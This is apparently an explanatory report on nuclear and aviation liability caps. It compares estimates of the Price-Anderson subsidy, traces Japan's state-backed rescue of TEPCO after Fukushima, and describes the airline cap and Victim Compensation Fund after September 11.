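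Charging owners $600,000 a year would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by less than 1 percent, and even $6 million a year would raise it by only 1 percent. But the chapter's inputs give an expected cost of $15,000 a year, not $600,000, because they describe an accident that does $500 billion of damage 3 times in every 100 million years. An expected cost of $600,000 would require an annual chance of about 1.2 in a million. The NRC study gave a maximum of one in a million for a fire that killed more than 1,000 people, so the error may be in the printed frequency. The Congressional Budget Office also warned against treating its figure as a precise estimate of the cost of liability.

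The German figure comes from *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011), a study by the insurance research firm Versicherungsforen Leipzig. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the study, which appeared three weeks after the Fukushima accident began. Günther and colleagues put the average amount an insurer would need to cover at €6,090 billion, while German law required plant owners to have €2.5 billion available.

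Most of the gap between this study and the American ones comes from how it turns that sum into a premium. The premium is €19.5 billion a year, which is what one plant would have to save at 2 percent interest to build up the full €6,090 billion cost of a disaster over 100 years. It is therefore the same whether the disaster is likely or almost impossible. It would equal the expected annual loss only if each plant had a €6,090 billion accident about once every 312 years. At odds of 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected annual loss would be €61 million.

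Günther and colleagues calculated that the premium, if collected over a century, would add between €0.139 and €2.36 to the price of each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. The higher figure is 17 times the lower, and Germany had 17 reactors, so the lower figure presumably applies if all of them paid into a single fund. The researchers admitted that a century was unrealistic for plants with working lives of 25 to 40 years. Collecting the money in ten years would raise the range to between €3.96 and €67.3 per kilowatt-hour. Almost nobody would buy electricity at such prices, but they are weak evidence of the value of a liability cap.

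### Why the estimates disagree

Engineers estimate accident frequencies by combining the chances of the separate failures that could lead to a meltdown. Their estimates vary widely even for one type of reactor. For the design used at Darlington, Heyes and Liston-Heyes found estimates of the worst category of accident that ran from 0.85 in a million per year to a supposed minimum of 11 in a million. Using the higher figure instead of the lower would make the subsidy about 13 times as large.

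The historical record suggests a higher accident frequency. After Fukushima, a committee member's paper for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission noted that the world's reactors had run for about 11,000 reactor-years since Chernobyl. It concluded that accidents were quite likely and that engineers should rethink models that consider one failure at a time. At one accident per 11,000 reactor-years, the subsidy in the $100 billion example would be $7.6 million, compared with $84,000 at one in a million.

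However, a record with only one accident is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 2,000, which would put the subsidy between roughly $200,000 and $42 million. The record also combines reactors of different ages and designs, so it may overstate the danger at a new plant. The engineering models can be specific to a plant, but they may leave out failures nobody anticipated.

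The damage from the worst accident is just as uncertain. Heyes and Liston-Heyes used $10 billion for the United States, the Congressional Budget Office $500 billion and the German authors €6,090 billion. If no accident could do more than $10 billion of damage, today's $16 billion cap would never apply and the subsidy would be zero. *Atomstromkosten und -risiken*, a German analysis written after Fukushima, estimated that insurance would cover 0.1 to 10 percent of the damage from a very serious accident, which leaves a hundredfold range for the damage.

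Part of this range depends on the value the estimator assigns to a life. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $5 million, an accident that causes 4,000 deaths does $20 billion of harm, which is $4 billion more than the cap. At $10 million, the harm is $40 billion, which exceeds the cap by $24 billion and makes the subsidy six times as large.

The cap may be worth less than its stated amount. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, notes that reactor owners would pay their premiums over about six years and that the pool shrinks as plants close. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the $15.0 billion pool is worth about $13 billion on the day of the accident. The difference hardly affects the subsidy for a $100 billion accident, but it raises the part of a $20 billion accident left uncovered by about half.

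A private insurer would also charge for the capital it holds to pay claims. Radetzki and Radetzki (2000), in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, imagined a 0.3 percent chance each year that one of 350 reactors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would do $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $60 million a year. But the accident could happen in the first year, so the insurer would need to start with a $20 billion reserve. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve would cost $1 billion a year, almost 17 times the expected loss.

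Whether to include this capital charge depends on what the estimate is for. An owner who had to buy private cover would pay it. A government can borrow after an accident, so it does not need to keep $20 billion in reserve, although taxpayers still carry the risk. The Congressional Budget Office's figure includes no charge for capital, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes added only 30 percent for overheads and profit.

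### The dispute over the word "subsidy"

Some defenders of the Act deny that it involves any subsidy. The economist Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that there would be an actual subsidy only if an accident exceeded the limit, which none has. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that customers already paid for Price-Anderson cover through their electricity bills. At another hearing, Senator Charles Grassley repeatedly asked whether the limit was a subsidy. A writer for AEI, a free-market think tank, called his questions misdirection.

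In *Regulation*, Heyes replied to Zycher and Fertel that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. He added that customers pay only for the cover below the limit, while the subsidy lies above it. Both points are correct. The NRC had also concluded in 1983 that the limits were significant enough to constitute a subsidy, though it did not try to measure it.

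A better argument against the formula is that a reactor owner has limited assets, so bankruptcy would limit what it could be made to pay even without a statute. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a pro-nuclear post on the blog Atomic Insights, makes this argument, which is an application of the judgment-proof problem. The post also quotes Rothwell, who co-wrote the 1990 estimate but later concluded in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* that the Act had given the industry "no direct subsidy".

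If a company worth $30 billion had the $100 billion accident, then, ignoring insurance, it would pay $30 billion under ordinary law and fail, leaving $70 billion unpaid. Under Price-Anderson, the industry would pay $16 billion. The statute would therefore save the industry $14 billion rather than the $84 billion in the formula, so at odds of 1 in 100,000 a year it is worth $140,000 a year instead of $840,000. If the company were worth only $5 billion, the industry would pay $11 billion more under the statute than under ordinary law, because the other reactor owners would have to contribute.

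Both calculations are correct, but the formula compares the Act with a requirement that owners have cover for the whole loss, while the bankruptcy argument compares it with ordinary liability law. Radetzki and Radetzki accept that limited assets would leave the largest losses to the state even without the cap, and they call that a subsidy too. They say airlines, chemical companies, oil shippers and hydroelectric dams also receive it, even though most of them face unlimited liability. If so, nuclear power has less of an advantage over its competitors, particularly hydroelectric power, than the formula suggests. Other sources of electricity also impose costs that their owners do not pay. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a 1992 study that put the environmental harm from Ontario's coal plants at 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour.

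Statements from government and industry suggest that the cap is worth a great deal. Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed the Act. In Canada, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that the utility could not have built its Point Lepreau plant without the liability cap. A saving of $600,000 a year would hardly affect a decision to build a plant costing billions. But a utility with other businesses could lose them all in one uncapped accident, and its directors may care about that possibility far more than its expected cost implies.

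Another defence accepts that the cap relieves owners of a cost but holds that full liability would do harm. A former White House economist, quoted by Econlib (2016), argued that if accident victims could expect full compensation, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors, which would increase the damage. This argument concerns what victims should receive, so a government could limit their compensation and still charge owners a fee, paid to the treasury, for the remaining risk.

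Switzerland has considered such a charge. In *Berechnung der Bundesprämie im Entwurf der Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung*, a study for the Swiss energy office, Schmeiser and Gatzert (2009) examined how to calculate a premium for the nuclear risks that the federal government insures. Kåberger (2019) would instead require owners to prove that they could pay for a large accident, possibly by issuing catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the accident happens. The interest buyers demanded would show the market price of the risk. But buyers would know no more than insurers about the chance of a meltdown, and would probably want a large margin for that uncertainty.

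## Fukushima: unlimited liability and the Japanese state's rescue of TEPCO

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japanese law put no limit on what the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to pay for harm to the public. That compensation is now estimated at ¥13.76 trillion (about $92 billion at 150 yen to the dollar), more than five times the American limit for an accident at one reactor. TEPCO did not have the money, so the state has advanced nearly all the compensation paid so far. Even if TEPCO meets its targets, the state will not recover everything until 2050.

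### The 1961 compensation law

When the Fukushima accident happened, Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961, English translation from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency) required a reactor's operator to pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. Nobody else was liable, so victims could not sue the company that built the reactor. Unless a contract provided otherwise, the operator could recover money only from a third party who had caused the damage on purpose.

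The Act also requires an operator to have ¥120 billion of financial security for each site before it may run a reactor. This amount had doubled from ¥60 billion at the start of 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*. Mondaq's *Nuclear Liability Caps in Japan* calls the requirement a cap, but adds that liability itself is unlimited. The Act caps liability only for foreign nuclear ships.

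Most operators meet the requirement with an ordinary liability policy from private insurers and a second contract in which the government, for a fee, covers losses that the policy excludes. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had to pay the ¥120 billion for Fukushima Daiichi. That amount covered about 1 percent of the compensation that TEPCO has since paid.

Under the Act, an operator owes nothing if the cause was "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" or an insurrection. The government did not apply this exemption, although the earthquake was one of the largest on record, and TEPCO accepted that it had to pay. If the exemption had applied, the government would have had to take "the necessary measures to relieve victims", but the Act does not specify how much relief they should get.

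Section 16 deals with damage that exceeds the security. The government "shall give" the operator the aid it needs to pay compensation, provided that the government considers this necessary for the purposes of the Act and the Diet, Japan's parliament, authorizes the money. The Act's purposes are to protect victims and to help the nuclear industry develop. Japan's unlimited liability therefore came with a backstop from the beginning, although the Act left the amount of aid to the politicians in office at the time. Section 16 directs aid to the company that owes compensation, whereas under Price-Anderson, Congress promised to consider further action for victims once the industry had paid up to its limit.

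### How the money reaches TEPCO

Within months of the accident, the Diet created a corporation to deliver this aid. Under the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011, available in English from Japanese Law Translation), it helps nuclear operators pay compensation promptly when they owe more than their financial security covers. It later took on decommissioning too.

The government gives the corporation special bonds, which the corporation can cash whenever it needs to. When TEPCO asks for money, the corporation cashes some of the bonds and passes the proceeds to TEPCO, which pays the claims. The government raises the cash by borrowing from financial institutions for one year at a time.

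Japan's Board of Audit reviewed these flows in a report to the cabinet in November 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) sets out its findings. The government has issued ¥15.4 trillion of the bonds, the most the budget allows. By March 2026, TEPCO had received ¥11.50 trillion from them, about 98 percent of the ¥11.68 trillion it had paid in compensation. The payments continue, and TEPCO (2026) announced further assistance in August and September.

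TEPCO receives this money as a grant, so it does not have to record a debt of ¥11.5 trillion, which would have made it insolvent. Instead, the corporation collects contributions and hands its yearly profit to the treasury. All Japan's nuclear operators pay a "general" contribution, which has totalled ¥194.6 billion a year since fiscal 2021 (Japanese fiscal years begin in April). TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of this. Only TEPCO pays a "special" contribution, which the corporation sets each year with a minister's approval.

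The special contribution depends on how well TEPCO is doing financially. It averaged ¥61.1 billion a year up to fiscal 2021, fell to zero in 2022 when high fuel prices pushed the company into loss, jumped to ¥230 billion in 2023 and was down to ¥40 billion by 2025. Adjusting the contribution keeps TEPCO solvent, but it also gives the corporation that collects it wide discretion over how quickly taxpayers are repaid. The auditors asked the corporation to explain why when it does not demand a special contribution.

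Like the American retrospective premium, the general contribution makes every operator help pay for one operator's accident. But American owners know before an accident what they might owe, whereas Japan created its pool after the Fukushima accident, so the other companies had to pay for a plant whose safety they'd had no financial reason to check.

TEPCO also needed capital to stay in business. In 2012 the corporation bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave the state control. The corporation still has more than half of the votes and could raise its holding above two-thirds by converting some of its shares. TEPCO needs the corporation's consent for any reorganization.

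The alternative was bankruptcy. Shareholders would probably have lost everything, and lenders much of what TEPCO owed them. Victims might also have lost out, because the 1961 Act gives them first claim on an operator's insurance money but not on its other assets. They would have had to compete with banks and bondholders for most of what they were owed. By rescuing TEPCO, the government protected the victims, but it also spared creditors who had lent to a company with unlimited liability and had presumably charged interest for the risk.

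### A bill that keeps growing

By late October 2012, TEPCO had paid about ¥1.33 trillion, according to OECD NEA (2019). By March 2026 it had paid almost nine times as much. The estimated final amount was ¥12.32 trillion in August 2021, and TEPCO has raised it at every revision since. The current estimate of ¥13.76 trillion consists of ¥8.46 trillion for evacuees, businesses and other victims, ¥3.76 trillion for decontamination and ¥1.55 trillion for storing the contaminated soil. The auditors expect further increases.

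Some of the growth came from court rulings. After evacuees had won a series of lawsuits against TEPCO, a government committee widened its guidelines on compensation for mental suffering in December 2022. About 1.48 million people became eligible for additional payments, and by March 2026 some 1.37 million of them had received a total of ¥348 billion, or roughly ¥250,000 each. When TEPCO began releasing treated radioactive water into the sea in August 2023, several countries restricted imports of Japanese seafood, and TEPCO has since paid about ¥90 billion for the resulting losses. Under a liability cap, victims or the state would have borne these later losses instead of TEPCO.

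Dismantling the plant is a separate cost, which TEPCO is supposed to pay from its own income by setting aside about ¥260 billion a year. The government has estimated this cost at ¥8 trillion since 2016. TEPCO's current recovery plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), which it wrote with the corporation, counts about ¥5.4 trillion that the company has already spent or expects to spend. The auditors' later figure is at least ¥5.83 trillion. The most difficult work has barely begun. In mid-2025 TEPCO added ¥903 billion just to prepare for removing melted fuel from reactor 3, and the preparations will take 12 to 15 years.

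The three reactors contain about 880 tons of this fuel debris, according to the 2026 Nippon.com article *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Two trial removals have produced less than 4 grams. Full removal will start in fiscal 2037 at the earliest, which makes the official completion date of 2051 "all but impossible". The auditors warned that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*). *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan*, a Yomiuri editorial (The Japan News, 2026), treats a cost above ¥8 trillion as unavoidable. If TEPCO runs short of money, it can apply to the corporation for help with decommissioning too.

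The government estimates the total cost of the disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, of which TEPCO should bear about ¥17 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco’s Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). The total matches the ¥15.4 trillion of bonds plus the ¥8 trillion for decommissioning, so it leaves some room for compensation to rise but none for decommissioning costs to do so.

### Who finally pays

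TEPCO's ¥17 trillion share is nearly three-quarters of the accident's cost, and it appears to have three parts: ¥8 trillion for decommissioning, about ¥5.1 trillion of contributions to the corporation, and ¥4 trillion that the government hopes to gain by selling its TEPCO shares. If the shares rise that far, the ¥4 trillion will be taxpayers' return on the ¥1 trillion they risked on a failing company, but the official accounts credit it to TEPCO.

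To gain ¥4 trillion, the corporation would have to sell its shares at an average of ¥1,500. They averaged ¥614.9 in fiscal 2025, which would yield a gain of only ¥1.05 trillion. These figures imply that it holds about 3.33 billion shares bought at ¥300 each, so each ¥100 rise in the share price adds ¥333 billion to the state's gain. The recovery plan links the ¥4 trillion target to yearly profits of around ¥450 billion. TEPCO hopes to exceed ¥300 billion by the early 2030s, but it expected to lose ¥641 billion in the year to March 2026, and according to the plan there is currently no visible path to the target.

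The auditors calculated how long the state would take to recover the full ¥15.4 trillion under different assumptions about the shares and TEPCO's special contribution. The final column below shows what remains after subtracting TEPCO's contributions and the gain on the shares. This remainder would come from the other nuclear companies and from state funds set aside for storing contaminated soil.

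| Assumptions | Gain on shares | Recovery ends | TEPCO's contributions | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO meets both targets | ¥4.00tn | 2050 | ¥5.14tn | ¥6.26tn |
| Special contribution stays at ¥40bn a year | ¥4.00tn | 2054 | ¥4.53tn | ¥6.87tn |
| Share price stays at its 2025 level | ¥1.05tn | 2059 | ¥6.58tn | ¥7.77tn |
| Both stay at their 2025 levels | ¥1.05tn | 2065 | ¥5.63tn | ¥8.72tn |

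If neither figure improves, the other nuclear companies would provide more than half of the money. The low share price would cost TEPCO money because it would pay contributions for longer. But if the shares did well and the special contribution stayed low, TEPCO would save about ¥600 billion, and the other companies would make up most of the difference. To the extent that they recover their contributions through electricity prices, households and businesses bear the cost, including many that never bought power from TEPCO.

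Taxpayers also pay the interest on these loans through the general budget, a cost the table leaves out. Until recently, Japanese interest rates were so low that the government spent only ¥50.8 billion on interest from fiscal 2011 to 2025. But at the March 2026 rate of 1.287 percent, interest on the ¥7.92 trillion outstanding costs ¥102 billion a year, two and a half times TEPCO's latest special contribution. In April 2026 the government added ¥71.5 billion to the fund that pays the interest, and the auditors expect the fund to run out by June 2027 without another top-up.

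If the government borrowed nothing more, the rate stayed at 1.287 percent and the debt fell evenly to zero, interest would total about ¥1.3 trillion if repayment finished at the end of fiscal 2050, or ¥2 trillion if it finished at the end of fiscal 2065. The total would probably be higher, because the government still has ¥3.9 trillion of bonds to turn into cash. Nobody in the nuclear industry has to repay this interest. The clearest subsidy in the rescue is therefore an interest-free advance, whose cost grows with each year that repayment is delayed.

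TEPCO was meant to provide about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning, but it averaged ¥427 billion between fiscal 2017 and 2024, a total shortfall of almost ¥600 billion. Its free cash flow has been negative every year since 2018. The government could demand larger payments, but that would weaken a company that it relies on to dismantle the plant and in which it is the main investor.

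### The courts on the state and the executives

Evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO, arguing that regulators should have made the company protect the plant against a large tsunami. Some lower courts agreed, but in June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable. It reasoned that even if regulators had acted, a seawall based on the estimates then available would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that struck.

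Later cases had similar outcomes. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits in which high courts had ordered TEPCO, but not the state, to pay. That August, 176 people who had fled to the northern island of Hokkaido settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum and dropped their claims against the government (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). Their lawyers called the amount insufficient, and the head of the group said they had accepted it because they could not endure any more exhaustion.

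These rulings affect who pays for the disaster. If the courts had found the state partly liable, it would have owed some of the compensation itself. Because they did not, the government can treat all the money it has given TEPCO for compensation as an advance and try to recover it from the industry.

TEPCO shareholders also sued former executives, seeking to make them compensate the company for failing to prevent the disaster. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay ¥13 trillion. The four could not have paid that sum, so the award mainly assigned blame, though it could still have ruined them financially. On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a massive tsunami. One of the four, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

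If the High Court's ruling stands, the executives owe nothing for their decisions. TEPCO itself still has to pay because the 1961 Act makes it liable regardless of fault. This rule makes it easier for victims to get compensation, but it also means that TEPCO's payments are little evidence of whether anyone was careless.

### Whether unlimited liability made TEPCO careful

TEPCO ran Fukushima Daiichi for forty years under unlimited liability for accident damage, which in theory should have made it weigh the full cost of a meltdown against the cost of a higher seawall. *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (Ramseyer 2012) argues that it did not, and that TEPCO built where it did because corporate limited liability meant it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown.

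A company has too little reason to prevent harm it could not pay for. Ramseyer thought this "judgment-proof problem" unusually severe for nuclear power. Every reactor owner routinely risks doing more harm than it could pay for, which most companies rarely do. If TEPCO's owners had ¥3 trillion to lose, they would give an accident costing ¥23.4 trillion about an eighth of the weight it deserved, even though no law capped TEPCO's liability.

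Section 16 weakened the incentive further. Anyone lending to TEPCO before 2011 could read in it that the government would probably help the company pay for a major accident. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to ask about seawalls, or to charge more interest when the answer is unsatisfactory. This is charity hazard among creditors, and the rescue will have strengthened it, since they did not have to write off any debt even after an accident as severe as Fukushima.

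Defenders of unlimited liability can reply that a manager who foresaw the consequences of a meltdown would have had a strong personal reason to prevent one. TEPCO's shares traded above ¥2,000 just before the earthquake, and a shareholder who held them until fiscal 2025 had lost about 70 percent. The state took control of the company, senior managers lost their positions, and four former executives spent almost three years under a judgment that would have bankrupted them.

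Under a liability cap, shareholders would still have lost the plant and managers would still have lost their jobs. Unlimited liability added a claim on TEPCO's profits for decades after the accident, so TEPCO will pay far more than it could have paid in 2011. But the people who decided how to protect the plant had little reason to care about payments that a state-controlled company would make in 2050.

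Ramseyer weakens his argument by describing the disaster as highly probable, on the grounds that massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century. If the plant faced a 1-in-100 chance of destruction each year, owners with ¥3 trillion at stake would expect to lose ¥30 billion a year. They should have been willing to spend up to that amount on protection every year, even if they cared nothing for the public. Limited liability explains TEPCO's choice better if the chance was small. At 1 in 10,000, protection would be worth only ¥300 million a year to the owners, compared with ¥2.3 billion to society.

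Even if a tsunami hits somewhere on the coast every century, Fukushima itself may be hit less often, so the true odds could lie between these figures. TEPCO's managers may also not have believed the danger was real. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could rise far above the plant's defences, but management asked for more research instead of building a seawall. Greater liability does little to change the behaviour of people who think an accident will not happen.

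The Onagawa plant, further up the coast, supports this explanation. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, was also a private utility with limited assets and operated under the same 1961 law. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, but Tohoku Electric had built it on higher ground and it shut down safely. A single comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that companies facing the same liability can judge the same hazard very differently.

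Ramseyer did not think that public ownership would solve the problem, because elected governments have their own reasons to neglect rare disasters. The Japanese state now controls TEPCO and depends on its profits to recover the money it advanced. The main hope for those profits is another nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where each restarted reactor should add about ¥100 billion a year to TEPCO's earnings. The government therefore loses money whenever TEPCO keeps a reactor there closed, yet it also decides how cautious the company must be. The first reactor restarted in January 2026 but soon shut down again because of a malfunction.

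## September 11: the airlines' liability cap and the Victim Compensation Fund

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed two airliners into the World Trade Center, one into the Pentagon and one into a field in Pennsylvania, killing nearly 3,000 people. Eleven days later President George W. Bush signed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001). The Act gave airlines cash and loan guarantees, limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they already held, and set up a public fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Congress wrote the Act after the loss, while airlines were warning that they might have to stop flying, whereas the American and Japanese nuclear laws had settled at least some of these matters before any accident.

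### The insurers' notice of cancellation

An airline's main insurance policy excludes war, hijacking and terrorism, so airlines buy separate "war-risk" cover. Before the attacks, the liability part of this cover cost about 2 cents per passenger, so even a large discount would not have rewarded an airline for better security.

Insurers could cancel this cover on seven days' notice, and on September 17 they announced that they would. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, their replacement policies paid at most $50 million for harm to third parties, meaning people and property outside the aircraft. The banks and leasing companies that financed the planes required at least $1 billion of this cover. The new cover cost $1.25 per passenger, or between $800 million and $1 billion a year for American airlines. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that week that many airlines had warned they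 would cancel all flights.

Most of the world's governments agreed to cover losses above $50 million for $7.50 per departure. On a plane with 100 passengers, that added 7.5 cents to the $1.25 per passenger, for a total of about $1.33. The insurer AIG later offered $1 billion of private cover for roughly $2.25 per passenger.

### The terms of the Act

Congress set aside $5 billion in cash for airlines' losses from the government's grounding order and for other losses that the attacks caused them before the end of 2001. Passenger airlines could share $4.5 billion and cargo airlines the rest. Each passenger airline could claim the smaller of its proven losses and a portion of the $4.5 billion based on its share of the industry's seating capacity. A carrier with a tenth of the capacity and $600 million of losses would therefore get $450 million.

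The Act also authorized up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, on stricter terms. A federal board had to find that an airline could not reasonably borrow elsewhere. The board could take shares or options so that taxpayers would gain if the company recovered. The airline also had to freeze, for two years, the pay of most employees earning more than $300,000.

The liability cap had no such conditions. An airline would owe no more than "the limits of the liability coverage" it maintained, whatever a court decided about its security. A commentary on the legal website FindLaw called this radical, because an airline that was partly to blame would still pay nothing from its own funds. Congress soon extended similar protection to aircraft makers, airports and property owners at the World Trade Center, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Aviation security bill approved*. A 2002 law added airport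 security companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*.

The fund would compensate people for death and injury, but the Act paid nothing for property damage above the cap. New York businesses suffered about $16 billion in property damage. If each of the two planes that hit the towers carried $1.5 billion in liability cover, close to the average that American airlines later held, the airlines' insurers would have owed at most $3 billion for all claims from those crashes. Property owners had to rely mainly on their own insurers, many of which then stopped covering buildings against terrorism.

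Congress set different terms for attacks in the next 180 days. The transportation secretary could limit an airline's liability to third parties to $100 million per attack, and the government would be responsible for anything above that.

### Thirteen years of federal war-risk insurance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a small war-risk insurance programme, dating from 1951, that mainly covered flights for the military. Under the 2001 Act the agency became the main war-risk insurer of American airlines. In 2002 Congress required it to cover aircraft and passengers as well as third parties, and limited the total premium to twice what each airline had been paying the government for third-party cover.

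The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* (September 2014) describes unusually generous policies that paid from the first dollar of a loss and covered vandalism and labour disputes as well as terrorism. The largest claim, for $9.6 million, came after a SkyWest employee wanted in connection with a killing seized an empty plane and drove it into an airport terminal.

By July 2014 the programme had accumulated about $2.2 billion and had paid only about $10 million in claims since 2001. But the FAA said the limit on premiums had kept them too low for the risk. The September 11 attacks caused an estimated $5.6 billion of aviation losses in 2014 dollars, equal to about 34 years of premiums at the 2013 rate of $165 million. If such attacks happen less than once every 34 years, the premiums were enough to cover them over the long run, though an early attack could still have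 emptied the fund.

Congress kept extending the programme, often through spending bills. In early 2007 PropertyCasualty360's *U.S. Airline Terror Cover Extended* (2007) reported another extension, although the Bush administration wanted private insurers to take over. A broker at Aon said insurers would sell the cover only at very high rates.

By January 2014 the programme insured airlines that carried 99 percent of American passenger traffic. The industry's trade group had opposed proposals to shrink it, warning that ending it would undermine the airlines' economic viability. Between April and August, 17 carriers left for private policies as prices fell, and the programme's share of traffic dropped to about 4 percent. The authority to sell the programme's policies expired on December 11, 2014, according to the FAA's *Aviation Insurance* page. The airlines probably needed federal cover in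 2001, but by 2014 most had shown they could do without it.

### How the fund set awards

The attorney general appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg as special master to run the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages. Feinberg could not consider whether an airline or anyone else had been negligent, and claimants could not challenge his decisions in court. The Act did not cap individual awards or the total, so the Treasury had to pay whatever he decided.

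For each person killed, the fund estimated the income the family had lost and added fixed sums for suffering: $250,000 for the victim and $100,000 for a spouse and each dependent. It then subtracted life insurance, pensions and government death benefits. The following example is for a hypothetical 40-year-old woman with a husband and two children. She would have earned $60,000 a year after tax, including benefits, for another 25 years and spent $12,000 a year on herself. For simplicity, the example assumes future pay rises offset the discount for paying the money early.

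| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost pay and benefits | $1,500,000 |
| Her own spending | −$300,000 |
| Fixed sum for her suffering | +$250,000 |
| Fixed sums for her husband and children | +$300,000 |
| Life insurance and other benefits | −$500,000 |
| Award | $1,250,000 |

If she had bought another $200,000 of life insurance, the fund would have paid $200,000 less, so her family would have gained nothing from the extra coverage. The fund did not deduct gifts from charities.

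Awards for civilian deaths and serious injuries ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, mainly because the fund based them on earnings. When it projected lost income, it counted no more than $231,000 a year, although Feinberg could make exceptions. He later concluded that Congress should have paid the same for every victim. In *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, Sebok (2004) replied that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. The families of high earners had the most to gain in court, and the fund could protect the airlines from lawsuits only if those families joined it.

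Feinberg, Biros and colleagues report in *Final Report of the Special Master* that 97 percent of the families who might otherwise have sued joined the Victim Compensation Fund. The fund paid $7.049 billion to the families of 2,880 people who were killed and to 2,680 injured people. Payments averaged more than $2 million for a death and nearly $400,000 for an injury. Feinberg and colleagues attributed the high participation to the fund's speed and certainty, and to its staff's efforts to meet families and explain what they would probably receive. The cap on the airlines' liability must have helped too, because families who sued would have had to share limited insurance money with owners of damaged property.

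Injury claims were less certain to succeed. A few days before the fund finished its work in June 2004, it had rejected 1,651 of 4,429 injury claims, according to Insurance Journal (2004).

### The families who sued

About 70 families were pursuing wrongful-death suits in 2004. The Act sent all such cases to the federal court in Manhattan, where Judge Alvin Hellerstein had refused to dismiss them in 2003. He held that the airlines owed a duty of care to people on the ground as well as to their passengers. The families could therefore try to prove that poor security had let the hijackers board.

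No jury ever decided whether the airlines had been careless, because every case was settled or dropped. Suing preserved the families' chance to learn in court what the airlines had done wrong, but it meant waiting up to ten years. The last family, that of passenger Mark Bavis, settled in September 2011. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center settled its property claim against American and United for $95 million in 2017.

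### The reopened fund

The first fund compensated people hurt at the crash sites within 12 hours of the attacks, or within 96 hours for rescue workers. It stopped accepting claims in December 2003. These limits excluded many people who worked in the debris for months or became ill years after breathing the dust.

In January 2011 President Obama signed the Zadroga Act, named after a New York police officer who had worked at the site and later died. The act reopened the fund to these people, with a fixed budget that Congress increased in 2015. The money began to run short, and in 2019 the special master announced large cuts to awards. Congress then passed the Never Forget the Heroes Act, which funds all eligible claims through 2090.

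The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the totals to the end of 2025. The averages below are simple divisions.

| | First fund | Reopened fund, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | More than 7,000 | 105,975 |
| People compensated | 5,560 | About 71,500 |
| Total awarded | $7.05bn | $16.88bn |
| Average award | $1.27m | $236,000 |

The two funds have awarded almost $24 billion in total, more than two-thirds of it since the reopening. In 2025 the reopened fund received 10,461 new claims and awarded $1.84 billion. Almost two-thirds of the new claims came from "survivors", such as people who lived, worked or studied nearby, rather than from rescue and recovery workers. The fund estimates that more than 400,000 people were exposed to toxins in the New York area alone, so its final cost could be much higher.

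Taxpayers bear the cost of the Victim Compensation Fund. The 2001 Act gave the government the right to seek repayment from anyone liable for a claim it had paid, but the liability caps also limited what it could recover. Congress did not require airlines to repay the fund through a ticket surcharge or any other levy.

### Who compensated the losses

In *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks* (2004), Lloyd Dixon and Rachel Kaganoff Stern of the research organization RAND identified $38.1 billion in payments to the people and businesses affected. Insurers had paid $19.6 billion, governments $15.8 billion and charities $2.7 billion, and nobody had yet received anything from a lawsuit.

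The government's 42 percent share of the total excludes aid to airlines and repairs to public buildings and transport. Including the full $5 billion in airline grants would raise that share to 48 percent, slightly more than insurers paid.

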